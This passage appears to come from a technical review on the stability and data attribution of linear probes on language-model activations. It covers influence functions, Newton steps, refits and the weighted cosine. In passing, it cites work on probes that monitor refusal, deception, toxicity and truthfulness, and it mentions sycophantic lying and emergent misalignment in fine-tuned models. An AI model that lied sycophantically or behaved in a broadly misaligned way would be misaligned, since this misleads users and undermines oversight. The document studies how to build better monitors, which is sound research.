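where the sum runs over the removed examples. Both p_i and H_new still use the old coefficients. Newton's method would repeat the step from each new position until the gradient reached zero. In linear regression a single step is exact, because the curvature doesn't depend on the coefficients. In logistic regression the factors p(1 − p) change as the coefficients move, so some error remains after one step.

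When labels are corrected, the Newton step gives the same estimate as the first-order formula. The Hessian of a logistic probe doesn't depend on the labels, so relabelling leaves it unchanged at the old coefficients. Any error in the estimate comes from the change in p(1 − p) as the coefficients move from their old values to their new ones.

For a single removed example, there is a simple relation between the two estimates. Define the example's leverage as

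h_i = p_i(1 − p_i) x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i.

This is the share of the Hessian, between 0 and 1, that the example contributes in its own direction. A standard matrix identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, then gives

H_new⁻¹x_i = H⁻¹x_i/(1 − h_i).

The Newton step for one example is therefore the first-order shift divided by 1 − h_i, which changes the shift's length but not its direction. A leverage of 0.05 lengthens the shift by about 5%, 0.5 doubles it, and 0.9 makes it ten times as long. Rubinstein and Hopkins call this corrected shift the rescaled influence function. To estimate the effect of removing a group, they add the rescaled shifts of its members. This needs no further matrix inversion, and in their experiments it took hardly any longer than the first-order formula.

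The leverages of the n examples add up to at most the number of features d, so their average is at most d/n. With 512 features and 40,000 examples, the average is at most 0.013 and the correction is usually negligible. With 4,096 features and 450 prompts, d/n exceeds 1 and so doesn't limit the leverages, which can approach 1 if the penalty is light.

Suppose a refused prompt has an activation at right angles to all the others, with a squared length of 4,096, which is typical of a standardised activation in Llama-3.1-8B. With λ = 10 and no constant, the probe gives this prompt a score of 4.5 and a refusal probability of 0.989. Its leverage is 0.82. Removing the prompt lowers its score to zero, because no other prompt affects the coefficients in that direction. The Newton step gives this drop of 4.5 exactly, but the first-order formula gives only 0.83. The first-order estimate is too low because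 it uses the prompt's prediction error, which is small only because the probe trained on that prompt. Real activations are correlated, so this is an extreme case.

Rescaling each example separately also ignores interactions within a group. Suppose two identical prompts each have a leverage of 0.4, and let u be the first-order shift from removing one of them. The first-order estimate for removing both is 2u. The sum of the rescaled shifts is 2u/0.6, or about 3.3u, while a joint Newton step gives 2u/(1 − 0.8), or 10u. The separate shifts add up to too little because each is calculated with the other copy still in the data, where it limits how far the coefficients move. Probing datasets often contain paired or reworded prompts, so an analyst removing several related rows should use a joint Newton step or a refit.

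### Removing all the exceptions

In the earlier example with twenty prompts and one feature, four prompts go against the trend. Two have x = +1 but the model complied, and two have x = −1 but it refused. The first-order shift from removing any one of them is 0.25. Each prompt's leverage is 0.16/3.2 = 0.05, so the rescaled shift is 0.25/0.95 = 0.263.

| Exceptions removed | First-order sum | Rescaled sum | Joint Newton step | Refit |
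|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.25 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.29 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.53 | +0.56 | +0.69 |
| 3 | +0.75 | +0.79 | +0.88 | +1.39 |
| 4 | +1.00 | +1.05 | +1.25 | no finite solution |

Removing all four exceptions lowers the Hessian from 3.2 to 2.56, and the joint Newton step is 3.2/2.56 = 1.25. The remaining 16 prompts are perfectly separable, so an unpenalised refit would increase β without limit. The Newton step can't reproduce this because it holds p(1 − p) fixed at 0.16. The actual value falls to 0.06 by the end of the step, so the loss is much flatter there.

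Although the estimates have an infinite error in the coefficient, their error in the predicted refusal probability at x = +1 is at most 0.08. That probability was originally 0.80. The first-order sum raises it to 0.92 and the Newton step raises it to 0.93, while it approaches 1 if an optimiser keeps running.

A penalty makes the refitted coefficient finite and the estimates of its shift more accurate. With λ = 1, β is 1.08 before the removal and 1.97 after it, a shift of 0.89. The first-order sum gives an estimate of 0.62 for this shift, and the joint Newton step gives 0.74.

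An analyst can also bound the error without refitting. Since the curvature is at least λ everywhere, the true solution lies within ‖g‖/λ of the estimated coefficients, where g is the gradient of the new loss at the estimate. With λ = 1, this bound is 0.77 for the first-order estimate and 0.42 for the Newton step, while the actual errors are 0.26 and 0.15. The bound becomes too loose to be useful when λ is very small.

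### Comparisons with refits

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the estimates with actual refits on six datasets. In each case they fitted a lightly penalised logistic regression to fixed features. The features were word counts for the spam task and came from frozen neural networks for the other five.

| Task | Features | Training examples | Features per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review (BERT) | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |
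| Cat or dog | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Car or truck | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Natural or artificial sound | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| Spam or ordinary email | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| Dog or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |

For every dataset except the film reviews, they removed groups containing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. They chose some groups at random, some because their members had similar features, and some because they had a large effect according to the first-order formula. Then they refitted the classifier and measured the change in its predicted probabilities on test examples, its test loss, and its loss on the full training set. They used a very strict stopping rule so that the refits converged.

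The first-order formula usually underestimated these changes. The rescaled estimates mostly followed the refits and agreed with the Newton step, but had visible errors on the sound data. These are changes in predictions and losses, so the results don't directly show how well each method estimates individual coefficients.

Researchers have often found that first-order estimates are too small but still rank groups of examples in roughly the right order. This happens when all examples have similar leverages, because the formula then underestimates every effect by a similar factor, which preserves their order. But on the cat and dog images, groups chosen in different ways had quite different errors, so a group with a larger first-order estimate sometimes had a smaller actual effect. First-order estimates are therefore not always reliable, even for an analyst who wants only a ranking. The rescaled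 estimates remained accurate on these images.

Rubinstein and Hopkins used the film reviews to test how the ratio of examples to features affects the estimates, drawing smaller and smaller random subsets of the 40,000 reviews. The first-order and rescaled estimates were similar when there were many more reviews than features. As the number of reviews fell, the first-order estimate became less accurate, while the rescaled one stayed mostly accurate but still had visible errors in the most extreme settings.

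On the dog and fish images, which have more features than examples, the first-order formula was accurate only when the penalty strength λ was large. In the Hessian, a large λI term outweighs the curvature from the examples, so removing some examples hardly changes the total. But choosing a large λ for this reason would be a mistake, because it also changes the probe.

In a further experiment, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a test image of a car or truck to the training set with the wrong label, fitted the classifier, and estimated how removing the image would change the classifier's score for it. The first-order formula tended to underestimate the effect, and the rescaled estimates were much closer to the results of refitting. This is probably because a classifier with many features can partly fit the wrong label, which leaves the image with a modest prediction error but high leverage. An analyst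 who uses the first-order formula to find labelling mistakes could therefore miss the mistakes that the probe has learned. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't regard the rescaled version as a secure defence against deliberate tampering either.

### How the errors grow

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, derived how the errors depend on the number of examples n, the number of features d, and the number of removed examples k. They assumed a logistic regression whose features follow independent normal distributions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the typical distances between the coefficient vectors are:

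| Distance | k examples removed at random | Worst choice of k examples |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to refit | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| First-order estimate to Newton step | (k + d)√(kd)/n² | (k² + d√(kd))/n² |

With k and d fixed, doubling the number of examples cuts all four distances to about a quarter. When d is much larger than k, the Newton step is much closer to the refit than the first-order estimate is, and for random removals this advantage grows roughly with √(d/k).

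The entries for random removals are easier to interpret relative to the shift in the coefficients. Removing k random examples moves the coefficients by roughly √(kd)/n. Dividing the entries by this shift gives a relative error of about (k + d)/n for the first-order formula and √(kd)/n for the Newton step. In the first-order error, d/n is the typical leverage, and k/n arises because removing a random fraction k/n of the examples removes about the same fraction of the Hessian.

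Dividing by 1 − h_i corrects the leverage error but leaves most of the k/n error. Rubinstein and Hopkins propose also multiplying the sum of the rescaled shifts by n/(n − k). In their theory, the result is about as accurate as the Newton step for random removals. For worst-case removals, dividing by 1 − h_i alone already comes close to the Newton step. With a strong penalty, the extra factor would probably overcorrect, because removing examples doesn't reduce λ.

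They checked the predictions by removing random examples from a simulated dataset with 65,536 examples and 512 features, and from the film reviews. On both datasets, the Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were substantially more accurate than the first-order and singly rescaled estimates, especially for large removals. They weighted errors in the coefficients by how much those errors change the scores of the training examples.

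The proofs require both k and d to be much smaller than √n. A probe with 4,096 features would need far more than 17 million training prompts to meet this condition, so the results don't strictly apply to the probes described earlier. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect nearly the same growth for random removals outside this range, but they don't prove it. When a probe has more features than examples, d/n exceeds 1, and we can conclude from the estimate of the relative error only that the first-order formula isn't safe to use unchecked.

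Earlier guarantees were even less informative. They assumed a minimum curvature everywhere, which in practice had to come from the penalty, and their error bounds grew like 1/λ³. The newer proof assumes a minimum curvature only near the end of the Newton step, but it also requires the Hessian to change little along the step. The example with four exceptions fails this condition when there is no penalty, because the loss keeps flattening as β grows.

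### Searching for the most influential prompts

So far, we have assumed that the analyst already knows which examples to remove. Finding the small group whose removal would change a conclusion the most is harder. Trying every group is impractical even for small datasets. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) point out in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* that 400 observations contain about a billion groups of four, so repeating a one-second analysis without each group would take 33 years.

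Their method uses the fact that first-order shifts add:

1. Choose the quantity of interest, such as one coefficient or the probe's score for a particular prompt.
2. For every training example, compute the first-order effect of its removal on that quantity.
3. Sort the effects and add up the k largest in the chosen direction.
4. Remove those k examples and refit.

The refit in step 4 measures the actual effect of removing this group. The most influential group must have at least as large an effect, so one refit gives an exact lower bound on the worst case.

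Broderick and colleagues applied the method to economic studies, including a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect of access to the loans on business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Using the formula, they identified one household whose removal should make the estimate positive, and a refit without it gave +0.40. Removing 15 households gave an estimate of +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which is positive and statistically significant.

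Such results can occur without outliers or a wrong model. To first order, removing a fraction α of n examples can move an estimate by at most √(nα(1 − α)) standard errors, or about 4.4 for 20 out of 2,000 prompts. If the effects of removing individual prompts followed a normal distribution, the largest 20 would add up to about 1.2 standard errors, so the actual change depends on how uneven the effects are. As n grows, the standard error shrinks, but the possible change from removing a fixed fraction α doesn't shrink to zero, so a precisely estimated coefficient can still depend on 1% of the prompts.

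If the first-order formula underestimates the effect of removing prompts, these searches can make a conclusion look more robust than it is. Suppose an analyst asks how many of the twenty prompts must be removed before the probe predicts refusal at x = +1 with a probability of at least 0.9. The coefficient has to rise by 0.81. By the first-order sum, removing three of the four exceptions raises it by only 0.75, so the analyst would conclude that all four must be removed. But refitting the probe without three of them gives a probability of 0.94. Refitting can confirm that removing a proposed group changes the conclusion, but it can't rule out that the search missed another group.

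Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, tested several methods for finding small groups of points (less than 1% of the data) whose removal reverses the sign of a coefficient in ordinary linear regression. Many of the methods missed such groups even in realistic data that was not designed to make them fail. In some cases, one point lay so far from the others that it pulled the fitted line almost onto itself. If such a point has a leverage of 0.99, the first-order formula gives only 1% of the true effect of removing it.

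A small cluster of distant points causes a different failure. Removing one point barely moves the fitted line because the others keep it in place, so single removals understate the effect of removing the whole cluster. Statisticians call this masking. Dividing by 1 − h_i doesn't correct it, and neither does adding up the exact effects of the single removals.

A simple greedy method passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests. It removes the most influential observation, refits, and recomputes all the effects before choosing the next one. Removing one point from a clump reveals the influence of the others. The method isn't guaranteed to find the worst group, and the tests covered only linear regression. But it suits probes well because they are quick to refit. With 2,000 prompts and 4,096 features, twenty rounds should take minutes at most.

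### Steps that the formula leaves out

All these estimates keep the rest of the fitting procedure fixed, but an analyst who retrains a probe often repeats the earlier steps too. In that case, even a perfect Newton step would leave out the effect of repeating those steps.

Recomputing the standardisation is the mildest case. The new means don't matter if the constant b carries no penalty, because b can absorb them. The new standard deviations do matter. In the original units of the activations, the penalty is (λ/2)Σ_jσ_j²β_j², so a change in σ_j² adds

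λβ_jΔ(σ_j²)

to the jth entry of the gradient change c. The analyst can include this term before multiplying by −H⁻¹. Broderick and colleagues' derivation covers any fitting equation that varies smoothly with the examples' weights, and this one does.

The term is usually small, but unusual activations can make it matter. If one of 450 prompts lies ten standard deviations from the mean on some coordinate, removing it lowers that coordinate's variance by 22% and spreads out the other prompts' standardised values by 13%. Part of the apparent shift in the coefficients is then a change of units, unless the analyst converts the coefficients from before and after the removal back to the original units.

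Choosing λ again is more disruptive. Removing a single prompt can make cross-validation select the next value of λ. In the example with twenty prompts, increasing λ from 1 to 10 lowers β from 1.08 to 0.40, four times the change from removing one exception at λ = 1. The first-order term for a change in λ is not useful for such a large jump. It gives a shift of −2.03, which would make β negative, but no penalty of this kind can reverse the sign in this example.

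The first-order formula fails when a change in the data changes which layer is best. The old and new coefficients then apply to different activations, so the difference between them has no meaning, even if both layers have the same width. This could easily happen with Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes, which scored almost equally well at ten consecutive layers. The analyst can still compare the two probes' predictions on the same prompts.

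Two refits are worth running. The first keeps the standardisation, λ and layer fixed. It shows how the data affect the coefficients and is the right refit to check the formula against. The second repeats the whole procedure and shows what would happen if someone retrained the probe in practice.

### Evidence from whole language models

Influence functions have a mixed record on the weights of entire language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then tried to identify which training examples were responsible for a harmful answer. When 8% of the examples were harmful, three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful one as most influential in at most 7% of cases for Llama and 21% for Mistral. Comparing each model's internal representations of the examples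 succeeded in at least 96% of cases.

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. The Hessian of a large model is too big to invert accurately, fine-tuning may not have converged, and changes in the parameters don't necessarily track changes in behaviour. The first two needn't affect a probe, which is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly and fit to convergence. A problem similar to the third can arise with probes, but the analyst can calculate the change in any prompt's score directly from Δβ.

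*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula assumes training reached a true minimum with positive curvature in every direction, an assumption that neural networks usually violate. Common fixes make the Hessian invertible but change what the formula estimates. Retraining a network also gives somewhat different results each time, so the effect of removing one example is uncertain. A penalised logistic probe avoids these problems because its loss has a single minimum.

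These studies also tested whether the highest-ranked examples were the ones a person would expect, rather than whether the estimated shift was accurate. Li and colleagues checked whether those examples belonged to the expected category. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. The highest-ranked examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the construction or fact. A method could predict the effect of retraining correctly and still do badly on such tests if the examples that matter most aren't the expected ones. So neither the failures nor the successes show how accurate the formula is for a convex probe.

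None of the studies in this section compares the formula with refits of a probe on a current generative language model. The film-review experiments are the closest in subject, but they use BERT, an older model that doesn't generate text. Their full dataset also has about 78 reviews per feature, whereas many probes have fewer prompts than features. The dog and fish images are closer to those probes in their ratio of examples to features. If the probes behave similarly, the first-order formula will underestimate the effect of removing examples unless the penalty is strong.

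An analyst can check the formula's accuracy on a particular probe with little computation, by comparing its predictions with the results of perhaps a hundred refits. Some refits should leave out randomly chosen examples and others should leave out high-leverage ones, while the standardisation, λ and layer stay fixed. The comparison should cover both the coefficients and the scores on new prompts.

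## How far coefficients move in practice

Several studies have refitted probes on new examples, new labels or activations from a retrained language model. Most report the cosine between two coefficient vectors. The cosine does not depend on the length of β or the constant b, so two probes with a cosine of 1 can still give different probabilities.

### Refits on different examples

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten probes to detect toxic answers by Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training. They prompted the model with toxic online comments, averaged the layer-20 activations over the tokens of each answer, and took the labels from a separate text classifier. Each probe was trained on its own 500 examples with the same procedure. The cosine between two probes averaged 0.25 and ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33. The probes were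 clearly more alike than random directions, which in a space of this size typically have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, but an average pair was still about 76 degrees apart.

The ten probes differ because each training set defines a different loss with its own minimum. Wehner and Fritz suggest that different samples lead the probes to "different local minima", but the penalised logistic loss is convex and has only one minimum for a given training set. Refitting a probe on the same 500 examples from a different starting point should therefore give the same coefficients. If they change, the optimiser stopped too early.

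The model gave toxic answers to about 22% of such prompts. Unless Wehner and Fritz balanced the classes, each training set had only about 110 positive examples for fitting more than a thousand coefficients, and so contained less information than its size suggests.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found much higher cosines. They took activations from a model's written-out reasoning and inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly. They then trained 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models, to predict whether the model answered correctly after the insertion. For each probe, they divided the questions into five parts and fitted the probe five times, leaving out a different part each time.

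Among the ten pairs of the five fits, the least similar pair had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For the difference of class means, computed on the same training sets, the least similar pair had a median cosine of 0.99 in both models. The coefficients moved noticeably even though an average Llama task supplied about 12,000 training activations, three times the number of coordinates. But those activations came from only about 200 questions per task, and activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

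The gap between 0.25 and 0.82 looks large, but much of it may come from the design. Any two of Mehrafarin and Konstas's fits share three quarters of their training data, while Wehner and Fritz's probes shared none. Suppose each coefficient vector is the sum of a common part and an error that depends on the training examples, and that the common part accounts for a share ρ of the vector's average squared length. Two probes trained on separate samples then have a cosine of about ρ. If they share a fraction q of their examples, they also share part of the error, and the cosine becomes about

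ρ + q(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.25 and q = 0.75, this gives 0.81, so Wehner and Fritz's probes might have looked about as stable as Mehrafarin and Konstas's if their training sets had overlapped as much. The comparison is rough because it relies on a first-order approximation, which treats the errors of individual examples as additive, and because 0.82 describes the least similar pair rather than a typical one. Mehrafarin and Konstas also chose the penalty separately for each fit, which may have lowered the cosine. In general, though, coefficients look more stable across cross-validation fits than they would across newly collected datasets.

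### Refits on changed activations

The activations can also change while the probe's training text and labels stay the same. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play 30 characters, such as Charles Darwin, using 300 question-and-answer examples for each. They then fitted a probe to the original model and to each fine-tuned version, using the same true and false statements. The coefficients of the new probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with those of the original model's probe, and all 30 new probes reached a cross-validated accuracy of about 96%.

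Both fits use the same 1,600 training statements, so their cosine doesn't show how well those statements determine the direction. The probe has 8,192 coordinates, so the choice of statements probably affects β considerably, but the two fits share most of that error. The penalty was also fairly strong, with C = 0.01. A second probe fitted on fresh statements would probably have given a lower cosine.

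Sturgeon and colleagues also applied both probes to both models, using 14,400 other statements:

| | Original probe, mean score | Refitted probe, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.89 | −1.32 |
| Fine-tuned model | −1.24 | −1.61 |

Replacing the probe lowered the average score by about 0.40, slightly more than the 0.32 drop from fine-tuning the model. On the Darwin model, the two probes still ranked the statements almost identically (rank correlation 0.99). Refitting a probe can therefore preserve its direction and ranking but still move the scores of many statements across a fixed threshold.

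The probe rotated much further after fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave more broadly. When Sturgeon and colleagues refitted the truth probe on a Llama model trained this way, its cosine with the original probe was about 0.58. This cosine was measured at layer 56 and the earlier one at layer 30, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

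The probe's rotation didn't track how much the model's behaviour changed. After persona training, the model identified itself as the character in 98% of answers, but the probe hardly rotated. The misaligned Llama model gave misaligned answers to only 6% of the test questions, but its probe rotated by more than 50 degrees. These probes predict whether a statement is true, so training didn't change their labels, as it would have for a probe that predicts the behaviour itself.

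Refitting a probe after fine-tuning doesn't always improve it. Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma to prefer the less toxic of two answers, as judged by a text classifier. On the fine-tuned model, the old probes had an AUROC of 0.87 and newly fitted ones 0.77. The fine-tuned model gave toxic answers 11% of the time, so the new probes may have had too few positive examples. Wehner and Fritz conclude that refitting generally restores accuracy, and their other training runs support this. However, they ran each experiment only once and describe the results as noisy.

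### Relabelling whole groups of statements

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) use a framework called P-StaT, with true, false, fictional and invented statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Fictional statements include "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and invented ones use made-up words, as in "Dostab is a scencer". They trained a probe to separate true statements from all the others. Then they relabelled a whole group of fictional or invented statements as true, refitted the probe, and tested it on held-out statements that really are true.

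The retraction rate is the share of true statements that the first probe classified as true and the second did not. The median rate across 21 language models stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medical treatments and 8% for word definitions.

These changes to the training data were sizeable. The fictional cities made up about 7% of the statements in their domain, and the largest group of invented word definitions made up about 24% of theirs. Relabelling those definitions as true raised the number of statements labelled true from 2,469 to 5,969 before the split into training and test data. To first order, relabelling each statement as true shifts the coefficients by H⁻¹x. The statements in a group have similar wording and probably similar activations, so their shifts largely add up. The combined shift changes the predictions p, and therefore the curvature, too much for the first-order formula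 to be accurate. A Newton step gives the same estimate for relabelling, so the analyst has to refit the probe.

The coefficients may have moved a lot even when retraction rates are low. The genuine true statements kept their labels, so the second probe was still trained on well over a thousand of them labelled true. Its direction could rotate a long way to accommodate the relabelled group and still classify these statements correctly. The retraction rate also counts only statements that stop being classified as true, so a probe that called every statement true would have a rate of zero.

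Dies and colleagues also tested the language models' own answers. They placed 100 statements from one of the groups at the start of a prompt and asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. The models now often abandoned answers that they had given without the extra statements:

| Statements in the prompt | Cities, median retraction rate | Word definitions, median retraction rate |
|---|---|---|
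| Invented, resembling true and false statements | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, resembling fictional statements | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, limited to those true within the fiction | 17% | 29% |

Dies and colleagues describe the relabelling and the prompts as two versions of the same change in assumptions, and unfamiliar statements tend to cause more retractions in both. But relabelling changes the probe's coefficients and leaves the language model, its activations and its answers unchanged, whereas adding statements to the prompt changes the activations and possibly the answer, and involves no probe. The gap between 2% and about 50% for cities therefore doesn't show that a model's internal representation of truth is stable while its answers are fragile. Testing that would require applying a fixed probe to the activations from the longer prompts.

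Unlike a plain logistic regression, the main probe in this study learns which tokens of a statement to use, so the results for convex losses may not apply to it. Dies and colleagues report broadly similar trends for a probe based on the difference of class means.

### Different coefficients, similar predictions

Two probes can have orthogonal coefficient vectors and still give similar scores on most prompts. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.95. One probe uses only the first feature, with β = (1, 0), and the other uses only the second, with β = (0, 1). The cosine between the coefficient vectors is zero, but the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.95. The scores are similar because the vectors differ only along the direction (1, −1), in which one feature rises as the other falls, and the data vary little in that direction.

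To account for this, one can weight the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations:

cos_Σ(β_A, β_B) = β_AᵀΣβ_B / (√(β_AᵀΣβ_A) · √(β_BᵀΣβ_B)).

The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores, and the square roots are the scores' standard deviations. The weighted cosine is therefore the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores. Σ is the covariance computed over all the examples together, unlike the within-class covariance used in discriminant analysis.

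A plain cosine can also overstate how similar two probes are. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 1). Their plain cosine is 0.92, but their weighted cosine is −0.6, because their coefficients on the higher-variance feature have opposite signs. Standardising the features removes this problem, but not the one caused by correlated features.

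In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used the weighted cosine to study truth probes in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained separate probes on several kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and on kinds of lying. One dataset covered sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. In another, the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement violated the user's expectations.

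Each probe worked almost perfectly on its own kind of data. The five truth probes also transferred well to one another, but their AUROCs were only about 0.55 on the two unusual kinds of lying. For every pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the two probes, weighted by the covariance of the test data. In a linear fit, this weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well the first dataset's probe worked on the second dataset, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data, the weighted cosine explained at least 95% of the variance, while the plain cosine explained as little as 1%.

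They attribute this to the activations varying mainly along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. Differences between probes in the other dimensions lower the plain cosine but barely affect any score.

The 98% figure is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is a correlation between the two probes' scores. The second probe separates the test data almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores will also do well. Computing the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on labelled data from the test domain, and anyone with those labels could measure the first probe's AUROC directly. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why transfer succeeds or fails than for predicting whether it will.

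A common direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly between datasets. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it performed about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. The mix of training data determines which of many workable directions the probe learns.

For refits, it matters which prompts are used to compute Σ. Two probes may agree on prompts like those in the training set but disagree on a new kind of prompt whose activations vary in other directions. An analyst should therefore compute the weighted cosine on the kind of prompts the probe will be used on, which requires no labels if both probes already exist. This would be a useful check on Wehner and Fritz's ten probes, whose scores may agree much better than a cosine of 0.25 suggests. After ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, the probes Wehner and Fritz tested still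 had average AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97.

### Weights and patterns

Even a perfectly stable coefficient vector can be misleading if one interprets it as the direction in which activations change with the behaviour. Mehrafarin and Konstas draw on a distinction that Haufe and colleagues made in 2014 between a classifier's weights and its activation pattern. The weights are the coefficients β. The pattern is

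a = Σβ,

where Σ is again the covariance of the activations. Entry j of the pattern is the covariance between coordinate j and the probe's score. It measures how that coordinate changes as the score rises, whereas β_j is the coordinate's multiplier in the score.

In the earlier example of discriminant analysis, the weights were (1.67, −0.83). Multiplying them by the within-class covariance matrix, which has variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, gives

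(1.67 − 0.8 × 0.83, 0.8 × 1.67 − 0.83) = (1, 0.5),

which is the difference of class means. Using the covariance of all the examples only makes this vector longer. Unlike the weights, the pattern correctly shows that both coordinates are higher for refusals.

In Mehrafarin and Konstas's 150 probes, the median cosine between the pattern and the difference of class means was 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. An analyst who used the largest weights to find the coordinates that change most with the label would probably have picked many of the wrong ones.

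Patterns and class means agree largely because of the algebra. In discriminant analysis they are exactly proportional, and lightly penalised logistic regression often comes close to the discriminant solution. The stability of the patterns, also 0.99, therefore adds little evidence beyond the stability of the class means.

The difference of class means is more stable than the weights of an unpenalised discriminant fit because it isn't divided by the variance. Along a direction with activation variance v, the sampling error of the difference of means is proportional to √v. The discriminant fit divides that error by v, so the error in its weights is proportional to 1/√v. If one direction has variance 1.95 and another has 0.05, the error in the difference of means is about six times smaller in the second direction, but the error in the discriminant weights is about six times larger. Activations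 with thousands of correlated coordinates have many low-variance directions, and the errors in those directions can dominate the discriminant's coefficient vector.

The cosine of 0.99 may also be partly due to the units. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the vectors in the original units of the activations, where a few coordinates with very large values could dominate the cosine. If those coordinates are stable, the whole vector will look stable.

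### Making coefficients more stable

A stronger penalty makes the coefficients less sensitive to the sample, mainly in directions where the data vary little. Take 100 prompts with p(1 − p) = 0.16 and the same two variances. Using the variance estimate from the first-order formula, and keeping p fixed for simplicity, the standard errors of the coefficients are:

| Penalty λ | High-variance direction | Low-variance direction |
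|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The penalty shrinks the average coefficient in each direction by about the same factor as its error, so the estimate in any one direction is no more precise relative to its size. The penalty stabilises β by giving the noisy directions less weight, which also discards any useful information they contained.

Choosing λ by predictive accuracy doesn't guarantee stable coefficients. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried eight penalties spanning seven orders of magnitude and kept the one with the best held-out AUROC, but the least similar fits had a cosine of only 0.82 to 0.84. An analyst who wants to interpret β could instead fit probes on two separate halves of the data at each λ, and choose a penalty that gives a high cosine between the two coefficient vectors without losing much AUROC.

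Averaging several probes is another option. A weighted sum of linear probes on the same activations is itself a linear probe, so the result is no harder to use. How much averaging helps depends on where the probes come from. If m probes come from separate samples, averaging their coefficients cancels part of the error, and the average has a cosine with the common direction of about

√(mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)).

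With ρ = 0.25, this is 0.5 for one probe and 0.88 for the average of ten. But the ten probes need 5,000 examples in total, and a single probe fitted on all 5,000 might do as well or better.

Bootstrap refits reuse the original examples. By the earlier first-order formula for random weights, the shifts from many refits average to zero, so the mean of the refits is roughly the original fit and has the same sampling error. Averaging can still help through effects that the formula omits, which may be substantial when there are more coordinates than examples. It can also help if each refit makes an unstable choice again, such as which layer to use.

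*HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used bootstrap averaging to predict factual errors before a model answers. For each bootstrap sample, it fitted logistic probes to the outputs of the attention heads (parallel parts of an attention module) and kept the best head in every layer. It averaged the scores over the samples and then over all layers. In 18 combinations of model and dataset, this average always had a higher AUROC than the single layer that looked best in training, by 0.55 to 5.15 points out of 100. The choice of a single layer was often unstable, and for one model and dataset it was different for each of five training sets.

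These gains come from combining layers, so they don't show how much the bootstrap contributed. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of learning weights from limited data by comparing equal weights for all layers with weights from discriminant analysis. With the full training data, the two differed by at most 0.72 points of AUROC. Weights learned from one sixteenth of the data did worse than equal weights in every case, by 0.2 to 9.2 points.

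Shrinking the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler one, which has a similar effect to a penalty, brought the learned weights to within 0.58 points of equal weights. Smaller datasets generally needed more shrinkage. Guo and colleagues chose the amount that performed best on the held-out data, so the 0.58-point gap is a best case. Their results concern a few dozen layer scores rather than thousands of activation coordinates, but the estimation problem is the same and would normally be worse with more coordinates.

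The difference of class means doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix. Its direction was much more stable than that of the coefficients in Mehrafarin and Konstas's comparison. However, it is often a weaker classifier, as in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' experiment with conflicting instructions. It is therefore better suited to describing how activations differ between two classes than to building the most accurate monitor.

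A direction can also be stable without changing the model's behaviour. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question by subtracting half the average unsuccessful activation from the average successful one. Rotating the model's activation to this direction before it answered raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they averaged the directions over all questions in a task and used the average for every question, accuracy stayed at 46%. This average isn't exactly the difference of class means, so the experiment doesn't test that direction, but it shows that averaging can remove the part of a direction that matters for an individual prompt.

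### Very few positive examples

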